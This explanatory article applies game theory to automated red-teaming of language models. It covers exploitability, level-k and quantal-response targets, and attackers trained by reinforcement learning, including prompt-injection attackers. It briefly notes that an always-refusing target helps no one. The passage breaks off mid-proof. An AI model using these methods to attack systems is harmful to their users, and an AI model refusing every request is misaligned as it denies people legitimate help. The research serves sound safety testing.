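# Why attackers trained against rational AI targets can miss the failures of irrational ones

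## What are a learned attacker, a rational target and an irrational one?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. People first red-teamed AI systems by hand, which is slow and expensive, and programs now do a growing part of the work. An automated red-teamer, or attacker, is usually a language model that has learned by trial and error to write inputs that make another AI system, the target, misbehave.

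Game theory, the mathematics of contests between decision-makers, provides most of the terms for describing how good an attacker is, and some training methods also use its theorems. The classical theorems concern players who never make mistakes, but AI systems make many, some of them the same way every time and others apparently at random. This section defines the terms needed to ask precisely whether an attacker trained against near-faultless opponents will find those mistakes.

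### One round of automated red-teaming

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a simple version of the procedure. Suppose the target is a customer-service chatbot. A goal generator picks something the chatbot should not do, such as giving out another customer's address. The attacker writes several candidate messages aimed at that goal, and the target answers each one. A scorer, often another language model, gives each answer a numerical score for how far it went along with the goal. Training then changes only the attacker, making it more likely to write messages like the ones that scored better than the rest of their group, and the next round begins. This is reinforcement learning, the standard method for training a program on rewards when nobody can supply the right answers in advance.

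The scorer need not be a language model. A fixed rule or a small classifier can work if the goal is simple enough. The scorer also need not be very capable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tried a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge, and also tried letting the target grade the attacks on itself. In this kind of testing, a failure is whatever the scorer counts as one.

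OpenAI runs the procedure at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page or a file. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target, read the results and revise before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks give zero reward to any attack that a real adversary could not have mounted. The target then resumes its task with the attack in place. The targets learn too, earning reward when they resist the attack and finish the task. Training both sides together is called self-play, while training an attacker against one unchanging copy of the target is called frozen-target training.

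### The same loop as a game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) models the contest as a two-player zero-sum game. The attacker chooses a prompt, the target chooses a response, and a reward model gives the pair a score between −1 and 1. The target's reward is that score, and the attacker's reward is its negative.

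Actual training runs are only roughly zero-sum. Wallace and colleagues describe their rewards as "typically asymmetric" because the target also has to complete its original task. If it botches the task without falling for the attack, neither side wins. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) points out that outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can have different payoffs. Some of the quantities defined below are then no longer single numbers. The zero-sum version is still the right place to learn the terms, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to show all of them. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

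A *strategy* is a complete rule for playing, which may involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a strategy, and so is playing each move with probability one third. A language model is itself a strategy, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most, on average, against a particular opponent strategy. "Always paper" is the best response to "always rock". A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move with probability one third. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the average payoff each side can guarantee itself by playing its equilibrium strategy, which is 0 for both players in rock-paper-scissors.

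*Exploitability* measures how much a strategy gives away to an opponent who knows it perfectly. Milec and colleagues define it as what a best-responding opponent earns above the value of the game. Write σ for the target's strategy, BR(σ) for the attacker's best response to it, u for the attacker's average payoff and v for the value of the game to the attacker. Then:

exploitability(σ) = u(BR(σ), σ) − v

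Since v is 0 in rock-paper-scissors, a target's exploitability there is simply the best average the attacker can get.

| How often the target plays rock / paper / scissors | Attacker earns with rock | with paper | with scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

From here on, a *rational target* is one that plays an equilibrium strategy and so has an exploitability of zero, which means that no attacker can do better than v against it. It can still fail, because if the game favours the attacker, v is above zero and even an equilibrium target loses that much on average.

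Exploitability is zero exactly at equilibrium, which makes it a convenient way to grade strategies. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives language models freshly generated payoff tables and uses exploitability to score the strategies they propose for both players. Figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same play, because some papers add both players' losses, some average them, and some, like Milec and colleagues', report one player's loss.

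Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the true best response, which is infeasible in a large game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) puts two-player limit hold'em poker, with about 10^14 decision points, at the edge of what is feasible. The no-limit version has about 10^160. The paper's alternative is to learn the best response. Once one player's strategy is fixed, that player is part of the environment, like the shuffling of the cards, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the most profitable way to play against it. An attacker trained on a frozen target is learning a best response in this way.

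A learned best response can fall short of the true one. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against three deliberately bad players in a simplified no-limit hold'em, whose exploitability was known from calculation. The figures are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game, summed over the two seats. A player who always folds can lose at most 1.50, and the attacker won all of it. A player who picks moves uniformly at random can lose at most 8.80, and the attacker won 8.71. But against a player who always calls, the attacker won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33. A learned attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the target's exploitability, and they can be well below the true figure even when the target is very simple.

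### Players who reason only a few steps

Economists have studied irrational play for decades, mostly in people, and two of their models recur in work on AI. The first describes limited depth of reasoning, and its standard example is a guessing game.

In a guessing game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees that, no guess above about 45 makes sense, and repeating the argument leaves only 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

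Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play the game for money. Among the 67 who played the two-thirds version, the average first guess was about 37, and nobody guessed 0. Nagel explains the guesses by starting from 50, which is the expected average of random guesses and also an obvious number to pick. Someone who expects an average of 50 should guess two thirds of it, 33.3. Someone who expects everybody else to work that out should guess 22.2, and one step further gives 14.8. After k steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. Nagel also ran the game with other fractions. With one half and with two thirds, almost half of the first guesses were near the one-step or two-step number, and in every version only 6 to 10 percent of people went three steps or more.

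Given what people actually guessed, the best guess in the two-thirds sessions was about 25, so a player who followed the theory and guessed 0 would have lost.

This is the *level-k* model. A level-0 player does not think about opponents, and the modeller stipulates what that player does. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) develops a related theory for games in which each player chooses among three moves. It also reports an experiment designed to detect five boundedly rational types, which differ in how they model other players and in how well they pick the best option given that model.

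In strict level-k, a level-3 player oddly believes that everyone else is at level 2. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) introduced the *cognitive hierarchy* variant, in which each player responds to a mix of all the lower levels in their true proportions. Those proportions depend on the average number of reasoning steps in the population. Camerer and colleagues found that averages between 1 and 2 account for the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 as a default. At 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the lower-level players to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. The player therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in strict level-k. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, compared with 14.8, so extra reasoning steps change the guess much less. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami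 and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two models are the extremes of a single formula, with a parameter for how heavily players weight opponents just below their own level.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013), a survey, concludes that people's first attempts at a game often depart systematically from equilibrium, and that models of this family often predict them better than equilibrium does. With practice, people can move closer to equilibrium. In one of Nagel's groups playing the two-thirds game, the average guess fell from 37.7 to 3.2 over four rounds.

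Deeper reasoning doesn't always bring a player nearer to equilibrium, as the guessing game might suggest. In rock-paper-scissors, if a level-0 player always plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again. Each of these players is perfectly predictable and has an exploitability of 1. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) built a five-player game for testing language models in which the best responses cycle through ten different moves, so a level-10 player does exactly what a level-0 player does.

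### Players who choose noisily

The second model keeps the player's eye on the payoffs and adds error. Under *quantal response*, better actions are likelier than worse ones, but every action has some chance of occurring. The usual version is the logit formula, in which the probability of action a depends on its payoff u(a) and on a precision parameter λ:

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / [sum of exp(λ·u(b)) over all available actions b]

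As λ approaches 0, the player's choices become uniformly random, and as λ grows, they approach a best response. The example below applies the formula to three actions with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0.

| λ | Action paying 2 | Action paying 1 | Action paying 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (low) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 1 (middle) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 (high) | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Mistakes that lose more payoff are always rarer than mistakes that lose less. Even at λ = 5, the target picks the worst action about once in 22,000 choices, which matters for a system that handles millions of requests. The size of λ is only meaningful relative to the scale of the payoffs, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Zhang and Sarkar therefore rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before applying the formula.

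Quantal response describes one player, given what the other does. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced a stronger idea, *quantal response equilibrium*, in which all the players are noisy and each has correct expectations about the others' noisy play. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give an example in which two players each choose between two locations. The first location pays 1 minus the probability that the other player goes there, and the second always pays 0.5. Suppose both choose noisily by a simpler rule than the logit, with probabilities in proportion to payoffs. A player who thinks the other will never go to the first location sees payoffs of 1 and 0.5, and so goes there two thirds of the time. This is a quantal response, but if both players reason this way, both are wrong about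 each other. In equilibrium, each player expects the other to go to the first location half the time, which is the only expectation that leads both to go there as often as expected. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that with the logit formula these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise shrinks to zero.

Camerer and colleagues explain that cognitive hierarchy models assume players best respond to beliefs about others that may be wrong, while quantal response equilibrium assumes correct beliefs but doesn't require exact best responses. Automated red-teaming usually looks more like the one-sided case that Milec and colleagues analyse, in which a noisy target faces an opponent that tries to choose as well as possible. The target in red-teaming may not anticipate the attacker correctly.

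### Two kinds of irrational target

An *off-equilibrium* target follows a consistent strategy that is not an equilibrium strategy. The poker player who always calls and the guesser who always stops at two steps are examples. Such a target makes the same mistake each time it gets the same input. An *erratic* target behaves very differently from run to run on the same input, as a quantal responder with a low λ does. An attack that works on it once may not work again, and one failed attack does not show that the input is harmless.

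The difference between rational and irrational targets is one of degree. Language models normally produce text by sampling from probabilities, so most vary at least a little. A target can also combine both faults. Some of the simulated opponents in Zhang and Sarkar's experiments reason to a fixed depth and then choose noisily around the answer, with λ set to 1, 3 or 10.

Random behaviour is not in itself a sign of irrationality, and whether it harms a target depends on the game. Choosing uniformly at random is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors and has an exploitability of zero, but in the poker experiment the player that chose this way was by far the most exploitable of the three bad players.

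"Rational" describes how a target plays a particular game and is a poor guide to how clever the target is. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. A rational target may also be useless or unsafe. In a game that penalises only harmful answers, a target that refuses every request cannot lose, so it counts as rational although it helps no one. Liu and colleagues guard against this strategy by mixing in harmless requests and rewarding the attacker whenever the target refuses one. If the judge is lenient, a target with zero exploitability can still do all the harm that the judge overlooks.

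## Why could an attacker that is optimal against a rational target miss an irrational target's failures?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an attacker that plays an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the target does. But a tester needs an attacker that finds the target's mistakes, and an equilibrium attacker can earn its guaranteed minimum against a badly flawed target without ever triggering the flaw. Most of the examples below are games small enough to check by hand.

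### What equilibrium play guarantees

The guarantee follows from the definition of equilibrium in one step. Write α* and σ* for the equilibrium strategies of the attacker and the target. Because σ* is a best response to α*, it keeps the attacker's payoff as low as any target strategy can. Any other target strategy σ leaves the attacker with the same or more:

u(α*, σ) ≥ u(α*, σ*) = v

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, add that no attacker strategy has a better worst case than this.

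Suppose an AI agent reads web pages and files but has time to screen only one carefully. An attacker can hide instructions in either. The table gives invented success rates for these attacks.

| | Target screens web pages | Target screens files | Target screens nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through a web page | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Attack through a file | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Equilibrium attacker (half and half) | 40% | 40% | 60% |
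| Best attacker for that target | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In equilibrium, the attacker uses each channel half the time, the target screens each half the time, and 40 percent of attacks succeed. A target that screens nothing makes a plain mistake, and the equilibrium attacker succeeds more often against it without changing its strategy. A target that always screens web pages is just as exploitable, since an attacker that used only files would succeed 60 percent of the time. But the equilibrium attacker still succeeds only 40 percent of the time, as it would against a target that plays perfectly.

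The equilibrium attacker gets more than v only when the target takes an action that is not a best response to it. Screening web pages and screening files are both best responses, so the attacker's payoff stays at v in whatever proportion the target combines them, even if the target is predictable. Screening nothing is not a best response, so it raises the attacker's payoff above v.

Some equilibrium strategies also profit more than others from an opponent's mistakes, because a strategy can be part of an equilibrium and still respond badly in situations that a rational opponent would never bring about. *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of university lecture notes, says that some equilibria in sequential games "leave value on the table" because they cannot capitalise on an opponent's mistakes.

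Against a fixed target, an equilibrium attacker can forfeit at most the target's exploitability, which is how much a best response would earn above the equilibrium value v. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) calculated this gain for 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with a one-chip ante. Exact best responses gained an average of 1.169 chips per hand. Half of the opponents played perfectly except for one or two glaring errors, such as folding the best possible hand. The other half made no single blunder but deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. A best response still earned between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand against them.

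### Scoring zero against everyone

Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. The equilibrium attacker plays each move a third of the time, and every move is a best response to it, so it gains nothing from the target's mistakes. Suppose the target plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An attacker's average payoff is s − p with rock, r − s with paper and p − r with scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so the equilibrium attacker averages exactly 0 against every possible target. That includes both a perfect player and one that always plays rock, which an attacker playing paper would beat in every round. A tester who saw only the equilibrium attacker's results couldn't tell these two targets apart.

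*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compares strategies in 1,000-round matches against 43 programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Uniform random play averaged 0.00 points per match, while the best program, Greenberg, averaged 288. One of the 43 programs always plays rock, and at least one rival beat it in all 1,000 rounds. The researchers also trained a player with a method designed to converge to equilibrium. This player was hard to exploit, but it averaged a small loss, and the researchers note that it "will not exploit the other players".

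An attacker that departs from uniform play can still miss a target's failures if it looks for the wrong pattern. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an opponent that endlessly repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. An attacker that models this opponent by counting its moves sees each move a third of the time and detects nothing to exploit, even though it could win every round by tracking their order.

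### Practising on a target that makes no mistakes

Training an attacker against a frozen target optimizes for a best response to that target, which is not necessarily an equilibrium strategy. If the target plays perfectly, many different strategies are best responses.

In rock-paper-scissors, every move earns 0 on average against a target that plays uniformly at random, so one move can outscore another only by luck. An attacker trained against this target could therefore end up with any strategy, such as always playing scissors. That strategy is a best response to the target, so more training against that target can't raise the attacker's average reward. But the attacker would lose every round to a target that always plays rock, while an attacker that plays uniformly at random would earn 0 on average.

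The same thing can happen in the screening example. Against a target that screens web pages half the time and files half the time, both kinds of attack succeed 40 percent of the time, so an attacker may well use only web pages. It then succeeds only 20 percent of the time against a target that always screens web pages. An equilibrium strategy would guarantee 40 percent, but a best response to an equilibrium target need not be an equilibrium strategy.

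A small imperfection in the practice target does not solve this problem. If one option is even slightly better than another, a best response always takes it. Li and Huang describe a best response to a nearly perfect opponent as "an extreme tie-breaking strategy". Of the counter-strategies they compared in Leduc hold'em, the most exploitable was the full best response to the opponent with the mildest flaws. A suitable opponent could have won 3.01 chips per hand from it, compared with about 6.1 from the worst possible strategy.

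Self-play avoids the flat reward, at least at first, because the target is also learning and changes its strategy as the attacker does. But if both sides reach equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, the attacker again scores 0 on average against "always rock".

Red-teaming differs from rock-paper-scissors in one respect. A chatbot that gives out a stranger's address has made a plain mistake, and any attacker that sends the right message benefits from it. But the attacker must still send that message, and training against a near-faultless target can teach it not to. A second invented test, with two attacks and two targets, shows how.

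| | Robust target | Erratic target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Attack 2 | 0% | 60% |

Suppose the attacker trains on the robust target and starts by using both attacks equally often. In its first thousand attempts, attack 1 succeeds about 25 times and attack 2 never does. Training shifts the attacker toward attack 1 until it has almost stopped using attack 2. The tester then runs the attacker on both targets, gets a success rate of 5 percent on each, and concludes that they are equally safe. Attack 2 would have succeeded 60 percent of the time on the erratic target, so the test understates that target's weakness by 55 percentage points.

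The guarantee still holds. A rational target that could choose between behaving robustly and behaving erratically would behave robustly, and the value of the game would be 5 percent. The attacker's only equilibrium strategy in that game is to use attack 1 alone, which yields 5 percent against both targets.

The example depends on the two attacks ranking in opposite order on the two targets. If attack 2 had worked 6 percent of the time on the robust target, the same training would have selected it and the test would have missed nothing. A strong practice target does harm only when the attacks that work best on it differ from those that work best on the target of interest, and no theorem establishes how often that happens with real AI systems.

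Even a little variety in the attacks would have exposed the failure. An attacker that used attack 2 in one attempt out of ten would succeed 4.5 percent of the time on the robust target, barely worse than before. On the erratic target, about six in ten uses of attack 2 would succeed, and the failure would be obvious if the results for each attack were examined separately. Training for the highest average score removes this variety because each use of attack 2 on the robust target wastes an attempt.

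### Aiming at the wrong depth of reasoning

An attacker can also assume too much of its target without assuming it is perfect. Suppose the target is a level-k player of rock-paper-scissors, who plays rock at level 0, paper at level 1 and scissors at level 2. An attacker that knows the target's level can win every round. If it guesses the wrong level and plays to beat that level, it ties or loses every round, and it always loses when its guess is one level too high. For example, an attacker that mistakes a level 1 player for a level 2 player expects scissors, so it plays rock and loses to paper.

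| | Level-0 target (rock) | Level-1 target (paper) | Level-2 target (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker aimed at level 0 (paper) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attacker aimed at level 1 (scissors) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker aimed at level 2 (rock) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Equilibrium attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker prepared for a more sophisticated target can still lose to a simpler one. The attacker aimed at level 1 expects a target that reasons about its opponent, and it loses every round to the level-0 target, which doesn't reason at all.

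Iocaine Powder, the winner of the first rock-paper-scissors competition, dealt with this by choosing its level of second-guessing during the match. Lanctot and colleagues explain that it made several predictions of the opponent's next move and built six strategies from each by repeated second-guessing, such as "the opponent expects me to expect this". It then played whichever strategy would have done best so far in the match. It averaged 255 points per match, and no other program in the population beat it by more than about 5 on average. An attacker that can watch its target and adjust may therefore exploit many kinds of irrational play at little risk.

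Ganzfried and Sun give several reasons why an attacker's model of its target can be wrong even after many observations. The target may change its strategy, or play one way at first to set a trap. Chance can also make a small sample misleading. However, they show that small errors in the model have a limited effect on the attacker's payoff. If every probability in the model is within δ of the truth, the attacker's average payoff differs from what it expects by at most M × N × δ, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and N is the number of actions available to the target. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that is off by no more than 5 percentage points on each move can mislead the attacker by at most 0.15 points per round. The attacker aimed at the wrong level does so badly because its model is off by 100 percentage points on two of the three moves.

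Skill at exploiting one set of flawed opponents also partly transfers to others. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to exploit the 43 programs, and it reached about 220 points per match. When they trained it on 33 and tested it on the other 10, it averaged only 120 to 130, but an equilibrium player would have scored about zero against the same 10.

### Attacks that make mistakes cheaper

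So far the target's errors have been fixed, and the attacker has only had to find them. A quantal responder's errors depend on what the attacker does, because the target makes a mistake more often when it loses less by making it. An attacker can therefore do better by reducing how much the target loses from a mistake, which can require moves that no equilibrium attacker would use.

The game below follows an example from Milec and colleagues. The numbers are the attacker's payoffs, and the target's payoffs are their negatives.

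| | Target plays A | Target plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays X | −2 | 8 |
| Attacker plays Y | −2.2 | −2.5 |

X earns the attacker more than Y whatever the target does, so Y is *strictly dominated*. A strictly dominated action is never part of a best response, so it is never part of an equilibrium strategy. In equilibrium the attacker always plays X, the target always plays A, and the attacker earns −2.

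Now suppose the target is a quantal responder with λ = 1 that knows how often the attacker plays each action. If the attacker always plays X, the target scores 10 points fewer with B than with A, and it mistakenly chooses B about once in 22,000 choices. If the attacker plays Y 84 percent of the time, the target scores only about 1.35 points fewer with B on average, and it chooses B 21 percent of the time.

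| How often the attacker plays Y | How often the noisy target plays B | Attacker's average against the noisy target | Attacker's average against a best-responding target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.005% | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 50% | 0.8% | −2.06 | −2.10 |
| 84% | 21% | −1.89 | −2.17 |
| Always | 57% | −2.37 | −2.50 |

Playing Y slightly lowers the attacker's score in every round, because A now gives it −2.17 on average instead of −2. The target's extra mistakes more than make up for that, and the attacker ends up at −1.89. This is only 0.11 better than equilibrium play, but an attacker practicing against a best-responding target would never learn to do it, because every use of Y lowers its score against that target.

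This effect occurs only if the target responds to the attacker's mix of actions. Against a target that plays A and B in fixed proportions, X is always better, whatever the proportions are. A language model with unchanging weights that sees one message at a time cannot know how often the attacker sends each kind of message, so an attacker trained against it has no use for moves like Y. The argument applies more naturally to a target whose developers keep retraining it on recent attacks, or to a long conversation in which the target can form expectations from earlier messages.

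In games that are not zero-sum, dominated actions can be useful even against a perfectly rational opponent. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives an example in which a player does better by publicly committing to an action that is worse than its alternative in every case, because the commitment changes what the other player chooses. In a zero-sum game, this kind of commitment helps only when the target makes mistakes.

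#### Two ways to plan for a noisy target

Milec and colleagues distinguish two solutions for an attacker that knows its target is noisy. In a *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*, the attacker chooses the mix that earns the most given how the noisy target will react to it. The 84 percent mix above is an example. In a *quantal Nash equilibrium*, the attacker plays a best response to the target's noisy choices, which are themselves a quantal response to the attacker's strategy. The attacker treats the target's error rates as fixed and doesn't consider that it could change them. In the game above, this attacker again always plays X.

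A quantal Nash attacker can do worse than an ordinary Nash attacker, which doesn't account for noise. Milec and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which, at λ = 1, the Nash attacker earns 1.6438 from the noisy target and the quantal Nash attacker earns 1.6366. Rescaling the payoffs gives a similar example for any other λ. The difference is under half a percent, and they report that the quantal Nash attacker usually earns more in practice, but the example shows that adjusting for a target's noise doesn't always help.

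The paper's largest experiment used a version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. Against a noisy opponent, an approximate equilibrium strategy earned 1.191 above the value of the game, while a strategy trained directly on that opponent earned 2.357. A third strategy, trained partly on the noisy opponent and partly on a best-responding one, earned 2.412. The equilibrium strategy's gain above the value of the game was therefore about half that of the other two. But the specialised strategies were much more vulnerable to a perfect opponent, which could win about 4 above the value of the game against them, compared with 0.115 against the approximate equilibrium strategy.

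Milec and colleagues also found evidence that practising against stronger opponents can help. They trained against opponents with a λ between 1.1 and 3 times that of the intended opponent. This often gave better results against the intended opponent, and about twice its λ worked best. Training at that level beat the quantal Nash strategy, but on average it did worse than training on a combination of noisy and best-responding opponents. Because the stronger practice opponents were still noisy, the finding supports practising on a target somewhat more rational than the real one, but it is little evidence about practising on a perfectly rational one.

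#### Why planning for noise is hard

A practical reason to assume a rational target is that it makes the mathematics easier. Ganzfried and Sun note that computers can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. Milec and colleagues prove that finding a quantal Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which makes it at least as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in general two-player games. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

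The best commitment against a noisy target is even harder to find in games with several moves. Milec and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the game is zero-sum. Their proof builds a game from a well-known puzzle, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The attacker assigns each number to a group, and the noisy target then chooses a group, whose sum is the attacker's payoff. If the sums differ, the target is more likely to choose the group with the smaller sum. The attacker does best when the sums are equal, so a program that could always find the best commitment could also solve the puzzle.

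A learning attacker can get stuck on a suboptimal strategy even in a small game. Milec and colleagues show a game with two attacker actions and four target actions in which the attacker's payoff has three separate peaks. A method that improves its strategy in small steps can stop at the lowest one. These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. Černý, Lisý and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, identify conditions under which a program can approximate the best commitment in polynomial time.

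### When interests are not strictly opposed

The guarantee that a target's mistakes never hurt an equilibrium attacker depends on the game being zero-sum, meaning that whatever hurts the target helps the attacker. In other games, a mistake can hurt both sides.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Each cell of the table shows the payoff of the player who commits first, here the attacker, and then the target's.

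| | Target plays left | Target plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays up | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Attacker plays down | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

The target always does slightly better by playing right. An attacker that assumes the target is rational can therefore ignore the left column, and it plays down to get 1.1 instead of 0.9. But the target loses only 0.1 by playing left, so a noisy target will play left fairly often. Up is the better choice if the target plays left more than about once in a thousand times.

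Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of λ = 7.6 from experiments with people, for payoffs between 0 and 1. At that value the target plays left 32 percent of the time. Playing down, the optimal strategy against a rational target, then earns the attacker −30.8 on average instead of the 1.1 it expected, while playing up would earn it 32.5. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium attacker could not average less than it expected.

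The main result of Wu and colleagues is that an attacker that can study its target learns more from a noisy target than from a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational target reveals only which action it likes best, while the frequency of a noisy target's mistakes also reveals how much worse it considers the other actions. If the attacker can see the probability of each response, it can learn everything about the target's payoffs that affects the target's choices by trying as many strategies as the attacker has actions. Earlier methods for learning from perfectly rational responses needed exponentially many trials in the worst case.

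Automated red-teaming is often not quite zero-sum either, and research on network security shows that results in such games can depend heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who commits first by placing decoys in a computer network, and an intruder who chooses a machine to attack and may make mistakes. These roles are the reverse of those in red-teaming, where the attacker commits first and the target may make mistakes. The usual analysis assumes that an intruder who finds several machines equally attractive will pick the one that is best for the defender. A slightly noisy intruder instead spreads its attacks evenly over the tied machines, so the usual analysis overstates the defender's payoff by the difference between the best of the tied outcomes and their average.

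Ties like these are common because the best plan against a perfect intruder often leaves that intruder indifferent between targets. In one of Rahman and colleagues' modelled networks, five machines were tied and the overstatement was about half a point. With an older system for scoring the same kind of vulnerabilities, nine machines were tied and the overstatement was about 17 points, on payoffs that ranged from −63.1 to −91.7. Planning for a noisy intruder improved the defender's actual results in all 144 scenarios in which the defender misjudged the intruder's rationality. The most damaging intruder in their model was moderately confused, with a λ of about 0.5, rather than perfect.

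*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of games. The best commitment against a perfect responder usually leaves that responder indifferent between two or more actions, so even a little uncertainty about its response can lead it to choose the wrong one. In zero-sum games the best commitment stays robust, because the committing player's payoff doesn't jump when the responder switches between actions it likes equally.

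### When there are more than two players

The guarantee no longer holds when there is a third player, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who disagrees with the other two pays each of them one point. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switched would lose 2 points, and everyone choosing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. Every player earns 0 in both.

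If the attacker plays its part in the heads equilibrium while the other two play theirs in the tails equilibrium, the attacker loses 2 points in every round, even though all three are following equilibrium strategies. Ganzfried and Sun explain that a game can have many equilibria, and that a player who picks one has no guarantee unless the others are following the same one. A red-teaming exercise already has three players if it includes a separate monitor as well as an attacker and a target, or if the target works alongside another AI agent.

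*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a way to hedge in these games too, by planning for opponents who usually play a best response but, with some small probability, do whatever is worst for the planner. If there is evidence about how an opponent really behaves, a model based on that evidence can replace the worst case. This extends the restricted Nash response, an earlier two-player method, to games with more players and partly shared interests.

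## Do automated attackers of language models assume a rational target, and do their attacks carry over?

Most automated attackers of language models do not assume that the target is rational. Their reward depends on what the target does, so a foolish mistake brings as much reward as a subtle one. Equilibrium play appears mainly in theorems about where training would end if it ran to completion. The choice of training target still matters because the model a tester later examines may fail in ways the training target did not.

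### What attackers train on

*ACEA* (2026) describes an arena for testing attacking and defending language models against each other. It distinguishes methods that tune an attacker on a fixed target from methods that train both sides together. Joint training has the closest ties to game theory. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays attacker and target in turn. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use two separate models because they expect opposite goals to pull shared weights in conflicting directions. They freeze one model while training the other, and switch every 15 steps.

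Of the methods described here, MAGIC comes closest to assuming a rational target. Its mathematics assumes that the frozen target always gives its best reply while the attacker trains. But the attacker's reward still comes from the real target's answers, including the bad ones.

Training an attacker against one frozen model doesn't require assuming that the model is rational. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way for comparison, and other researchers have trained attackers against frozen Go programs. Profit-driven red-teaming, which rewards the attacker for what it earns at the target's expense, doesn't need a rational target either.

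A tester who cannot train on the real target can develop attacks on a stand-in and then try them on the real one. This works only if the two models share weaknesses, and they may share them whether or not either is rational. An attacker can also train against a population of different targets, as OpenAI's GPT-Red does.

| Training target | Example | Does the method assume equilibrium play? |
|---|---|---|
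| Improves alongside the attacker | Self-RedTeam, MAGIC | Only in the theorems |
| One frozen model | Liu and colleagues' comparison attacker | No |
| A stand-in | Attacks developed on an open model for use on a closed one | No, but it assumes shared weaknesses |
| A population | GPT-Red, whose targets also learn | No |

### The theorem behind Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the target answers every prompt safely. In the game they use for the proof, an unsafe answer earns the target −1 and a safe answer earns 0 or more. A plain refusal is safe but unhelpful, and they assume it earns 0.

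The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the target is at equilibrium but gives an unsafe answer to some prompt, y.

1. An attacker that always sends y would hold the target to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker plays a best response, so it does at least this well. The target therefore averages −1 or less.
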